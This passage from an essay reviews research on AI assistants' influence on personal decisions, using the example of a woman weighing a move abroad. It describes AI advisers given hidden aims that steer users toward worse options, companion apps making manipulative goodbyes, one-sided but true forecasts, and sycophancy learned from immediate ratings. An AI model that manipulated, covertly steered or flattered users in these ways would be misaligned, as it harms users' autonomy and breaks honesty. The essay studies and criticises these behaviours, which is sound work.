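Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that many choices come out roughly the same however they are worded, and that large, reliable framing effects are hard to find. Even where presentation does matter, that doesn't mean someone has to design it for a purpose, just as many old cities grew up without a planner. Koralus accepts that some defaults are necessary, since people would be overwhelmed if they had to think about every choice. An assistant could list Mara's options in the order they arrived, or at random. The order might still sway her, but nobody would have picked it to move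 her in a particular direction. If the assistant uses the forecast to choose the order, its developers are responsible for that decision and can't excuse it by saying that some order was inevitable.

### How the people who decide for others feel

Deciding for other people provokes feelings in the planner, though these arguments mostly treat the planner as a calm outsider. Dolan, Krekel and Swanke (2024), in *Affective paternalism*, studied this in December 2020, between two rounds of Covid restrictions in the UK. They asked people to imagine a new pandemic in which they could either leave their community under restrictions for two years or prescribe a pill that would end the restrictions but might kill some of those who took it. The 164 people in the final sample said what risk of death they would accept, on nine levels from 50% down to 0.1%, for themselves and for young, middle-aged and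 older people. They gave their main reason each time.

| Main reason for the choice | Share |
|---|---|
| It is what I would choose for myself | 41% |
| I feel least uneasy choosing this | 28% |
| It is what they should choose | 18% |
| It is what they would choose | 7% |

Only the last reason comes close to meeting the "as judged by themselves" test, and hardly anyone gave it. People who went by their own unease also made more cautious choices. When deciding for young and middle-aged people, they accepted a risk about one and a half levels lower than those who tried to match what the group itself would choose.

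The study is small, especially the group behind that 7%, and the participants were ordinary people making imaginary choices. They also chose their own reasons, so something else, such as a cautious temperament, could explain both the unease and the lower risk. Dolan and colleagues note that caution may be sensible when a mistake could kill someone. But a person who picks the option that makes them least uneasy is partly looking after their own feelings.

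The people who design and approve a program can feel unease even though the program does not. A developer can easily picture a user who followed the assistant's advice, moved abroad and was miserable. It is harder to picture one who stayed at home and missed a better life, because that user will probably never find out or complain. Developers who want to avoid causing a bad move may therefore build in a bias towards staying put. An anxious developer can affect millions of people, far more than an anxious official deals with. On the other hand, a company can write its rules without time pressure, and Dolan and colleagues expect feelings to matter less when people have time to deliberate. The company can also test its rules and change them for everyone at once.

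### One program, millions of people

Scale also makes steering harder to challenge. If a city puts warning labels on every sugary drink, everyone sees them and can argue about them. Koralus points out that personalised nudges take away this shared experience. Mara's assistant might discourage her from moving while her colleague's assistant encourages him to move, and neither would have any reason to suspect a policy. A general notice that the assistant "may contain nudges" would be of little use.

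Koralus also asks who would buy such a system. People might hire an assistant to find them a flat, but few would pay for one that showed them gruesome pictures whenever they wanted a fizzy drink. He concludes that AI versions of many existing nudges make sense only if someone other than the user controls the system. Some people would still want such nudges, as Ted might, and some gamblers chose to be restrained by pressing the panic button. This differs from being nudged by someone else, because they asked for the restraint and could have decided against it.

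Finally, a program that steers millions of people can cut off the evidence that would correct it. Mill wanted "different experiments of living" because people find out what a way of life is worth by trying it. In the earlier example, self-selection led the assistant to underrate life abroad for people with Mara's profile. If the assistant persuaded all of them to stay, none of them would go abroad and report being happy there, so it would keep giving the same wrong advice.

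## What happens to people's own judgment when they defer?

Mill thought judgment improves only with use. If he was right, Mara's judgment could suffer if she lets an assistant decide for her, even if its advice is good and nobody means to steer her. About three-quarters of the people in the UK trial said they had followed a chatbot's advice on a personal problem, so any such harm could be widespread. Researchers have looked for this harm in chat records, which show what people do but not why, and in experiments, which can identify causes but mostly last a single session.

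### Asking for an answer or asking for help

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) calls a language model an "oracle" when someone treats it as an authority on a subjective personal question. The paper describes four kinds of judgment that people can hand over to a model and, for each, a way to use the model while keeping the judgment themselves. The examples are messages Mara might type.

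| Task | Handing the judgment over | Keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | "Does my mother's silence mean she's hurt?" | "What are some ways to read her silence?" |
| Judging right and wrong | "Is it selfish of me to leave?" | "What might people disagree about here?" |
| Choosing | "Should I take the job?" | "How could I approach this decision?" |
| Writing | "Write to my parents and tell them I'm going" | "Make my letter to them warmer" |

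Cheng and colleagues used a language model to sort about 68,000 public messages into these categories. Roughly 60,000 came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT models from February 2023 to May 2024. The rest came from a collection that researchers gathered in 2026. In WildChat, requests to interpret a situation or judge right and wrong made up a growing share of the personal questions, while requests for help with planning made up a shrinking share. As a share of all messages, only the increase in interpretation was still clear. The 2026 collection covers a single period, so the public data can't show whether the trend continued. The trend may also reflect a change in who used the service, rather than individuals becoming more deferential.

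The better evidence on whether people defer more over time comes from 52 Americans who donated their chat histories, a total of 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The share of messages that treated the model as an oracle rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.80 with time. But the donors regularly used chatbots for personal matters, and it's unclear from the records whether habit, better models or events in their lives caused the rise.

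Before seeing records of their AI use, participants ranked asking for different perspectives as their second most common use and asking for a decision as their fourth. In the records, asking for a decision was the most common use and asking for perspectives was the second least common. Only 12 participants correctly named their own most frequent use.

Of the 52 people, 35 expressed surprise after seeing a report on their messages. Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right, and 4 wanted to use it more. Nineteen planned to rely less on it for answers. One wrote that they tend to let AI decide when under stress or facing a big decision, and to work things out for themselves once life returns to normal. Mara faces a decision of this kind, with two weeks to answer a job offer.

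People also seem to defer more to AI than to another person. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned 520 people to discuss an upcoming decision with either an AI or what they thought was another participant. A language model wrote the replies in both cases. People asked for an oracle's answer in 20.0% of their messages to the AI and 11.1% of their messages to the supposed person. Random assignment makes this causal evidence, though the model may have replied differently when posing as a person, which could explain part of the gap.

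### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Some deference is harmless, and *Who's in Charge?* tries to distinguish it from the kind people would regret. It calls someone disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. By this definition, losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower someone. For example, a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to go where they want.

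The researchers, two of the four from Anthropic, used Claude to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They couldn't see users' real values, so they mainly rated the potential for three kinds of distortion:

- **Distorted beliefs:** the conversation could leave the user believing something false. In a severe case, the AI confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- **Distorted values:** the user hands moral judgments to the AI. In a severe case, they do so systematically.
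- **Distorted actions:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values. In a severe case, they do this with many decisions in different parts of their life.

If Mara asked once whether to take the job and then made up her own mind, that would probably count as mild.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. That would still be 76,000 conversations a day if there were 100 million in total. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

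*Who's in Charge?* identified cases of actual harm from what users wrote later in the same conversation. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a decision months later is unlikely to return to the old chat to report it, and someone with a false belief usually doesn't know it is false.

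The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. So users seem to give harmful conversations low ratings mainly when they have noticed the harm. These findings are correlational. Distorting conversations also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the AI, its users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

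### False certainty

Deferring can also change how sure people feel. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. People could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice could not be a sensible way to save effort.

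In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. In another, people who could consult AI got only 10% of the answers right, compared with 28% for those who couldn't, yet their average confidence was 76 out of 100, against 30 for the others. It helped a little to give people 10 cents for a correct answer, take away 10 cents for a wrong one, and show them a reminder before each question. Under those conditions, people with AI declined 8% of the time and those without it 41%. Showing the advice automatically had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

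These are causal findings, but they come from an AI that the researchers had set up to fail. Newer models often got most of the questions right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which the advice was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. People answered about 46% of questions correctly on their own, 71% when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong. If the AI is right a fraction q of the time, people who have access to it should get

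71q + 31(1 − q) = 31 + 40q

percent right on average. That is better than working alone whenever q is above about 0.38, so deferring to a mediocre adviser can still pay. The trouble is that people hardly distinguished good advice from bad. Once they had opened the chat, they followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time.

Nobody knows q for forecasts about emigrating. A fluent answer from the assistant could make Mara feel sure about a question that neither of them can settle.

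### Less practice

Liu, Christian and colleagues tested Mill's claim about practice more directly in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In one experiment, US adults solved 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more. People who had used the AI solved 71% of these problems, while people who had worked alone solved 77%. An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules for excluding participants had probably left more weak solvers in the AI group. People who had used AI also skipped more problems afterwards in the earlier version, but the difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the improved one.

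How people used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. The 61% of AI users who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is correlational, but the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

Learning fractions is an imperfect guide to making life choices, because someone practising fractions finds out at once whether an answer is right, while people who predict their feelings often don't learn from the result. The kidney patients, for example, misremembered how bad they had felt. Mara may therefore have less forecasting skill to lose than Mill's argument implies. She might lose more by not working out what she cares about, or by not getting used to deciding under uncertainty, but Liu and colleagues' experiments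 don't test either.

### Acting on a prediction

A prediction can affect a choice even if nobody discloses it. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a well-known puzzle in decision theory. The game works like this:

1. Box A contains $1. Box B contains either $3 or nothing.
2. The player may take both boxes or only box B.
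3. An AI has already predicted which the player will do. If it predicted "only B", box B contains $3. If it predicted "both", box B is empty.
4. The player chooses without seeing the prediction, knowing that the contents can no longer change.

Players could take box B alone or take both boxes, which always paid $1 more. When a random device set the contents, 26% of players in the first study and 15% in the second took only box B. When players thought an AI had predicted their choice, 41% did so in the first study and 42% to 45% in the second. Across the two studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39. The players were randomly assigned, so the effect is causal. No AI system actually analysed the players to predict their choices.

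Taking only box B can make sense to someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability p, that player expects 3p dollars from box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − p) from both boxes, so box B alone is better only if p is above two-thirds. Players in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took both. At 62%, box B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes $2.14, so the average player should have taken both, whether or not they treated their choice as evidence. Naito and Shirado suggest that players who take one box narrow the futures they consider. Of the four possible combinations of prediction and choice, these players act as if only the two in which the AI is right could happen.

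Predictions by people have the same effect. In a third study, participants read stories such as one about a job applicant waiting to hear from a company. The company has already made its decision, based on a prediction of whether the applicant will interview elsewhere. On average across the stories, 27% of participants gave up the extra opportunity (in this story, the other interview) when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

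Naito and Shirado also report that predictions can come true because people respond to them. In a fourth study, people played five rounds and saw the result each time. The AI always predicted "only B" for half of them and "both" for the other half. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, even though it never learned anything. The increase came from the players for whom it always predicted "both". They kept finding box B empty, so more of them began to take both boxes. That is a sensible response to an empty box and doesn't require faith in the AI, but it still shows how a system can appear to improve because people adapt to it.

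A forecast of how someone will feel could come true by changing how they feel. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) reports a study in which a sensor measured the skin conductance of 64 people. The system described the readings as a sign of being "alert and engaged" or "stressed", or gave no description. The description significantly changed how people judged their own emotions, and some overrode their own judgment because they believed the system had privileged information.

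Suppose Mara would rate a year at home at y₀ if she heard no forecast, and that hearing a forecast F moves her feelings a fraction λ of the way towards it. She will then feel

y = y₀ + λ(F − y₀)

and the assistant's error will be only (1 − λ) times what it would have been. If she would have rated the year at 8, the assistant predicts 6, and λ is 0.3, she will rate it at 7.4. The assistant will seem to have been off by 1.4 points instead of 2, and it will look more accurate because it made her year worse. The 0.3 is invented, and the 2018 study concerned emotions at the time, not a year ahead.

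If she stays because the assistant predicts that she will be happier at home, nobody can check the forecast against how she would have felt abroad. She may also come to like staying once she can no longer go, and then conclude that the assistant was right.

### Narrower choices

When a system makes the choice itself, it can narrow what people try. Suppose someone spends 60% of their evenings at home and 40% out. A system that picks the likelier option every evening would keep them in every time, even though it had learned their habits perfectly. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, measure this kind of variety with a formula from information theory:

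H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ k

Here pᵢ is the share of choices in category i and k is the number of categories. H runs from 0, when every choice falls in one category, to 1, when choices are spread evenly. The person above has an H of 0.97, while the system's choices for them have an H of 0.

Their first study uses data from 2007 to 2012 on about 110,000 pages that 1,000 US Facebook users had followed. The researchers took pairs of pages that the same person followed and asked GPT-4o to choose one. A general version received no information about the person, while a personalised version received their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. For comparison, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random. This comparison is weak because a person who had to choose might also have favoured the more popular page.

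The second study fixed that by having 348 people choose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, then having general and personalised AI systems choose for them. The table gives each system's difference from the comparison in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| | Facebook pages, general AI | Facebook pages, personalised AI | Films, books and podcasts, general AI | Films, books and podcasts, personalised AI |
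|---|---|---|---|---|
| How unusual the choices were | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | about 0 |
| Psychological variety | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

For Facebook pages, psychological variety means how much the personalities of the pages' followers differed. For films, books and podcasts, it is a numerical measure of how different the items were.

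The general AI favoured popular options in both studies. It reduced the variety of topics in the first study but increased it in the second. The personalised AI kept people more distinct from one another but tended to narrow each person's range of choices. The losses were larger when an AI chose one item at a time, and when it had data on the person's earlier choices of the same kind. An assistant that had tracked Mara for a year and picked her evenings one by one would meet both of these conditions.

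Both studies show what AI systems pick, but nobody in either study delegated a choice or lived with the result. Columbia Business School therefore goes too far when it says in its summary that people who rely on AI agents make more similar and less varied decisions. When an AI only reordered the list and people chose for themselves, the variety of their choices didn't change significantly.

Delegation doesn't always make people more alike. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated for them as buyers and sellers. The results depended on who had written the instructions and were, if anything, more varied than when people negotiated directly.

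### Advisers old and new

People have always taken hard decisions to others, including priests, astrologers and the oracle at Delphi. Being influenced by an adviser isn't in itself a loss of judgment. In Naito and Shirado's stories, human experts had more influence than AI. Cheng and colleagues argue that the older oracles often helped because their answers were vague. People had to interpret the answers, and their reactions could reveal what they already wanted. Mara could use her assistant in the same way, by noticing whether she feels relieved or disappointed when it tells her to stay.

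Advice can also lead people to reconsider. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 people in 30 decision settings and found that AI advice on average moved them away from their first leanings. Most of the experts they surveyed had predicted the opposite. The result is evidence against the idea that chatbots mostly repeat people's opinions back to them more confidently, though moving away from a first leaning doesn't necessarily mean choosing better.

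Delegation can also free attention. If Mara's assistant compares the tax rules and visa conditions, she has more time to talk to her parents and to people who have moved. That would probably improve her decision, and she still decides the part that depends on her values. The experiments on films and fractions didn't give people anything more important to do with the effort they saved, so the results reflect the drawbacks of delegating but not this benefit.

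How these costs and benefits add up over the years is unknown. One of the longer experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), lasted three weeks. By the end, people who talked to a chatbot that affirmed their views were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. The donated chat histories cover almost four years, but they all come from regular users, so they can't show how those people would have decided without AI.

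## How can the same forecast be used to manipulate?

Suppose the foreign company will pay the maker of Mara's assistant a fee if she signs by Friday. If the assistant can predict that she would regret turning the job down, it can probably use the same data to predict which fear would make her sign tonight.

### One forecast, two aims

A helpful assistant and an exploitative one would start from the same facts about Mara, x. The helpful one would look for the option a that gives her the highest expected wellbeing W. The exploitative one would look for the message m most likely to make her sign:

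Helpful: choose a to maximise E[W(a) | x]

Exploitative: choose m to maximise P(she signs | m, x)

Exploiting Mara is easier than helping her. To help her, the assistant has to predict how she will feel over several years in a country where it has no record of her moods. Exploiting her only requires predicting how she will react to a message in the next few minutes, and forecasts of feeling are most accurate over short periods. The assistant also finds out at once whether the message worked, while nobody may ever learn whether the job was good for her.

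Mara exaggerates how long she would be lonely abroad. A helpful assistant would tell her how long loneliness usually lasts for people who move. If a local employer were paying to keep her, an exploitative assistant could leave her exaggeration uncorrected or add to it. To exploit the error, it would need to know what she expects to feel, even if that expectation is wrong.

Advertisers can use predictions of how people will feel to time their ads. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) cites a journalistic investigation that found Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Facebook denied offering tools that target people by their emotional state. A prediction that a teenager is about to have a bad evening could just as well prompt an offer of support.

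### Three accounts of manipulation

A forecast that is true but one-sided is a hard test for philosophers' competing accounts of manipulation. Suppose the assistant is right that moving would raise Mara's sense of purpose by 1.7 points and lower her average daily mood by 0.7. It shows her only the figures for purpose. It does this on an evening when she feels her career is going nowhere, because it predicts she will be easiest to persuade then. It doesn't mention the fee. She signs, and a year later she is glad she went.

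*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser et al., 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. By that definition the assistant manipulated Mara, even though the figures were true and she is happy with the result. She knew she was looking at a forecast, but she didn't know that it was incomplete, why it came that evening or who was paying. If the assistant had told her all this and she had still signed, it would not have manipulated her, because its influence would not have been hidden.

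The usual objection is that some manipulation, such as a guilt trip, is open. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is only sometimes hidden, and that manipulators are people who don't care whether their influence helps the other person see the reasons for and against a choice. By Klenk's definition, the assistant is also manipulating Mara, because it would have shown her the mood figures instead if they had been more likely to make her sign.

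Other philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason. On a version Sunstein has defended, influence is manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Mara reflected on a real advantage of the job and acted on it, so on a strict reading nobody bypassed her reason. One could still argue that her capacity to deliberate wasn't sufficiently engaged, because she couldn't weigh a drawback she hadn't seen. But every adviser leaves something out, so this account needs a further rule about which omissions count as manipulation.

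Robert Noggle proposed that manipulators try to give people faulty beliefs, desires or emotions, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous of a faithful wife. Mara's belief about her sense of purpose was correct. If the one-sided display led her to assume that her mood would also hold up, it gave her a false belief, and the assistant manipulated her. If she simply didn't think about her mood, she may have given purpose too much attention, but that is hard to judge without a view about how much attention it deserves. Noggle judges influencers by their own standards, so an adviser who sincerely thought purpose was what mattered would not be manipulating her, but one who only wanted the fee would be. This test is hard to apply to software, which can learn during training to exploit people without anyone intending it.

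| Account | Did the assistant manipulate Mara? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | She knows about the omission, the timing and the fee |
| Bypassing reason | Not clearly, because she reasoned from a true figure | Her low mood, and not the figure, made her sign |
| Faulty beliefs or emotions | Yes, if she wrongly assumed her mood would hold up | She already knew that her mood would fall |

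The hidden-influence account fits this case best and guilt trips worst. Manipulation may come in more than one form, in which case an assistant that passes one of these tests could still fail another.

### Is it wrong if she ends up better off?

Influence can be manipulative even when it helps the person. If Mara's sister tricked her into a good decision, it would still be a trick, and people commonly complain that someone manipulated them for their own good. This is a problem for defending the assistant on the grounds that helpful influence can't be manipulation, though some definitions lend that defense support, such as Anne Barnhill's, which refers to influence that is typically against a person's interests.

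Susser and colleagues think that manipulation can cost people money but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy. On that view, manipulating someone wrongs them even if the outcome is good. If a friend secretly invested Mara's savings and doubled them, she might be delighted with the money and still object that the friend had no right to gamble with her savings.

Someone who judges actions only by their results would reply that Mara has lost nothing she cares about. This reply is most persuasive in emergencies. If a man is about to kill himself and a friend lies to keep him talking until help arrives, few people would blame the friend. So strong enough reasons can probably justify manipulation.

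Mara's case gives the assistant no such reason. She has two weeks, and it could have shown her both sets of figures. If she gives mood a weight of w and purpose the rest, the advantage of going is

1.7(1 − w) − 0.7w = 1.7 − 2.4w

which is positive as long as w is below about 0.71. If she gives mood less weight than that, she would have gone after seeing everything, and the assistant gained nothing for her by hiding half of it. If she gives mood more weight, the assistant got her to act against her own priorities. That she is glad a year later doesn't settle the matter, because people tend to warm to choices they can't reverse.

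We also know only in hindsight that the move turned out well. When the assistant chose what to show Mara, its forecast was uncertain and its maker had a fee at stake. A company that allowed itself to manipulate people whenever it expected them to benefit would be judging its own conduct. Mara could avoid this problem by arranging the influence herself. She could ask the assistant to bring up her ambitions whenever she seemed to be losing heart, without telling her it was doing so. Each reminder would be covert, but she would have chosen the plan.

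### Advisers with hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how much an AI adviser with a hidden aim can influence people's choices. They gave 233 participants three imaginary situations each. Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a fight with a close friend. Participants rated four options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One version of the adviser tried to help, another had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of influence tactics from the psychological literature.

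PNAS published the study in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the advisers with hidden aims multiplied the odds of preferring the worse option by roughly five to eight. The share of people who preferred it rose by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reports that people chose badly five to eight times more often, but odds and frequencies differ. A rise from 28% to 66%, for example, multiplies the odds by five and the frequency by only 2.4.

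Most people didn't hold the bad advice against the adviser:

| Share who called the adviser helpful | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser that tried to help | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Adviser with a hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Adviser with a hidden aim and a list of tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The list of tactics didn't reliably increase the effect, but it may have made the adviser's hidden aim easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people who met the adviser with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the other adviser with a hidden aim. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 9.7% and 8.1%, and their differences from the helpful adviser's 2.5% could be due to chance. People seeking personal advice may be less likely to suspect anything, although the advice also influenced them less.

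The participants were choosing for an invented person and lost nothing if they chose badly. The researchers also decided which option was best. Their judgment is easy to accept when the alternative is a product that doesn't exist, but more debatable when the alternative is venting anger after a quarrel.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided both problems by using small sums of real money and a question with a provable answer. Investors first decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. For someone who invests x each time, the final payout is proportional to

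(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

When x is 100, the first fund pays 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 and the second pays 94 × 0.97 = 91.2, so the second pays more however the index moves. When x is below about 67, the first pays more.

The study had 3,700 participants, including those who played advisers and banks. Most conditions had about 300 investors. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so with advice from GPT-5 mini or a person.

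| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional on commission (smaller sample) | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The same chatbot could thus prevent mistakes or cause them, depending on its instructions. It could mislead even people who would have chosen correctly without it. Among investors for whom the second fund was better, 87.7% chose correctly on their own, but only 48.4% did so when the chatbot with no stated interest promoted the worse fund. Among the other investors, that chatbot raised the share choosing correctly from 28.1% to 74.4% when it promoted the better fund.

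Telling investors about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. They knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which fund would earn it, so they had a reason to be suspicious without knowing which advice to distrust. A more specific warning might work better, but some evidence suggests it wouldn't help much. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment in which chatbots promoted sponsored products and explicit labels didn't significantly reduce their influence. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that, in experiments with over 2,500 people, biased autocomplete suggestions shifted opinions on subjects such as the death penalty, even when people were warned beforehand.

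These results are a problem for the view that manipulation has to be hidden. Even if an influence no longer counts as manipulation once it is disclosed, it can do just as much damage.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, comes closer than these experiments to isolating what happened to Mara, who saw only true information. In the study, 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent and recommended a policy. At each of four analytical decisions they had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the specialists didn't know about the coin. They followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked later to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than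 half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

An honest but one-sided case can therefore strongly influence even experts. But both options were defensible, so the specialists had no strong reason to resist, and following the agent may have been a sensible way to save time. Mara would have more reason to resist a suggestion that she leave her family.

### Goodbyes on companion apps

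Some commercial chatbots already make emotional appeals to keep people talking. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer users an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, noticed that users often say goodbye before they leave, so the app can detect when they are about to go. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

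The researchers sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps, each after a short chat in which GPT-4o played the user. On five of the apps, they coded 37.4% of the replies as emotionally manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. These replies appealed to guilt or curiosity, for example, or ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for wellbeing and produced none, so companion apps evidently don't have to manipulate users who say goodbye. The audit can't show whether developers designed the manipulative replies or the models learned them in training.

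De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one scripted reply. On average, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages after a neutral reply, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages after an appeal to their curiosity, and 42 seconds after an appeal to guilt. Enjoyment didn't explain the difference. Curiosity explained only a small part of the effect of the curiosity appeal, about 6 or 7 seconds in a follow-up experiment. Anger led people to write more in reply to all the appeals. Many people also stayed to be polite. In a sample of those who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave.

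In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and imagined using the app. They rated every appeal as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Guilt and talk of physical restraint made them more inclined to quit the app, but the appeal to curiosity did not. A company that tested replies only for their effect on usage and cancellations would therefore probably keep the reply that made people stay longest.

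A minute and a half is a small loss, and the participants were being paid to take part. Users who open an app several times a day would lose more, but the study followed participants for only one session. The appeals were also mostly made openly, which is hard to reconcile with the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser and colleagues could answer that users see the plea but not the commercial reason for its timing. That is plausible for some users, but it doesn't explain why a plea still seems manipulative when the user recognizes that reason.

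### How much would an emotional profile add?

None of these systems had anything like the assistant's year of records on Mara's moods. The fund chatbot had data on how much each person had invested, and the companion gave everyone in a group the same scripted reply. Sabour and colleagues gave all their advisers, including the helpful one, a short personality profile of each participant, so the profile's effect is unknown. De Freitas and colleagues found that the appeal to curiosity worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, which suggests that it didn't depend on a relationship. But we can't infer much from such short conversations about a companion someone has used for years.

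The best-known attempt to change feelings on a large scale had a tiny effect. For a week in January 2012, Facebook removed some of the positive or negative posts from the feeds of about 689,000 users, without asking them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words, by about one word in a thousand. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations. The experiment caused an outcry over consent. It is weak evidence for or against the power of emotional profiles to manipulate people, because it measured the words people used rather than their feelings, and filtered posts without predicting how any particular user would react.

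The later experiments suggest that a profile isn't necessary, since a hidden aim and a fluent conversation were enough to change many people's choices. A profile might still make an adviser more dangerous by revealing that Mara fears disappointing her father more than being lonely, or it might add little, as the list of tactics did. The people in these studies had a few minutes and nobody else to consult. Mara would be harder to persuade because she has two weeks, and her parents and friends can tell her things that the assistant has left out.

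## What goes wrong when a system is rewarded for making people feel good?

The adviser with a hidden fee manipulated Mara because its maker stood to profit. An assistant could also mislead her without any such motive if its developers trained it to raise the score she gives when it asks how she feels.

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, a system tries out replies, each reply earns a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. Suppose the reward is Mara's own rating of how she feels:

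rating = V(life, standards) + e

Here V is how good her life is by the standards she holds at the time, and e is anything else that affects the number she enters. The assistant can raise her rating in three ways. It can improve her life, for example by encouraging her to ring a friend she has been avoiding. It can raise the rating without improving her life, by asking for it just after praising her. Or it can change her standards so that she is easier to please. If all three raise her rating by the same amount, they also raise the reward by the same amount.

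### Flattery today, regret next year

Suppose Mara shows the assistant her budget for the move. An honest reply points out that she has set nothing aside for emergencies. She rates it 6 today and 8 in a year, when she has seen that it was right. A flattering reply calls the budget careful and realistic, which she rates 8 today and 5 in a year. A reward based on today's rating therefore favours flattery. If the reward gives the later rating a weight of d and today's rating the rest, the two replies earn

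Honest: 6(1 − d) + 8d = 6 + 2d

Flattering: 8(1 − d) + 5d = 8 − 3d

Honesty earns more only if d is above 0.4. When a company trains on ratings that users give on the spot, d is 0.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models took users' side 49% more often than people did. The study included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of these cases. This flattery can be hard to recognise. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to be unemployed for two years to their girlfriend. A model called this "unconventional" but suggested that it came from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

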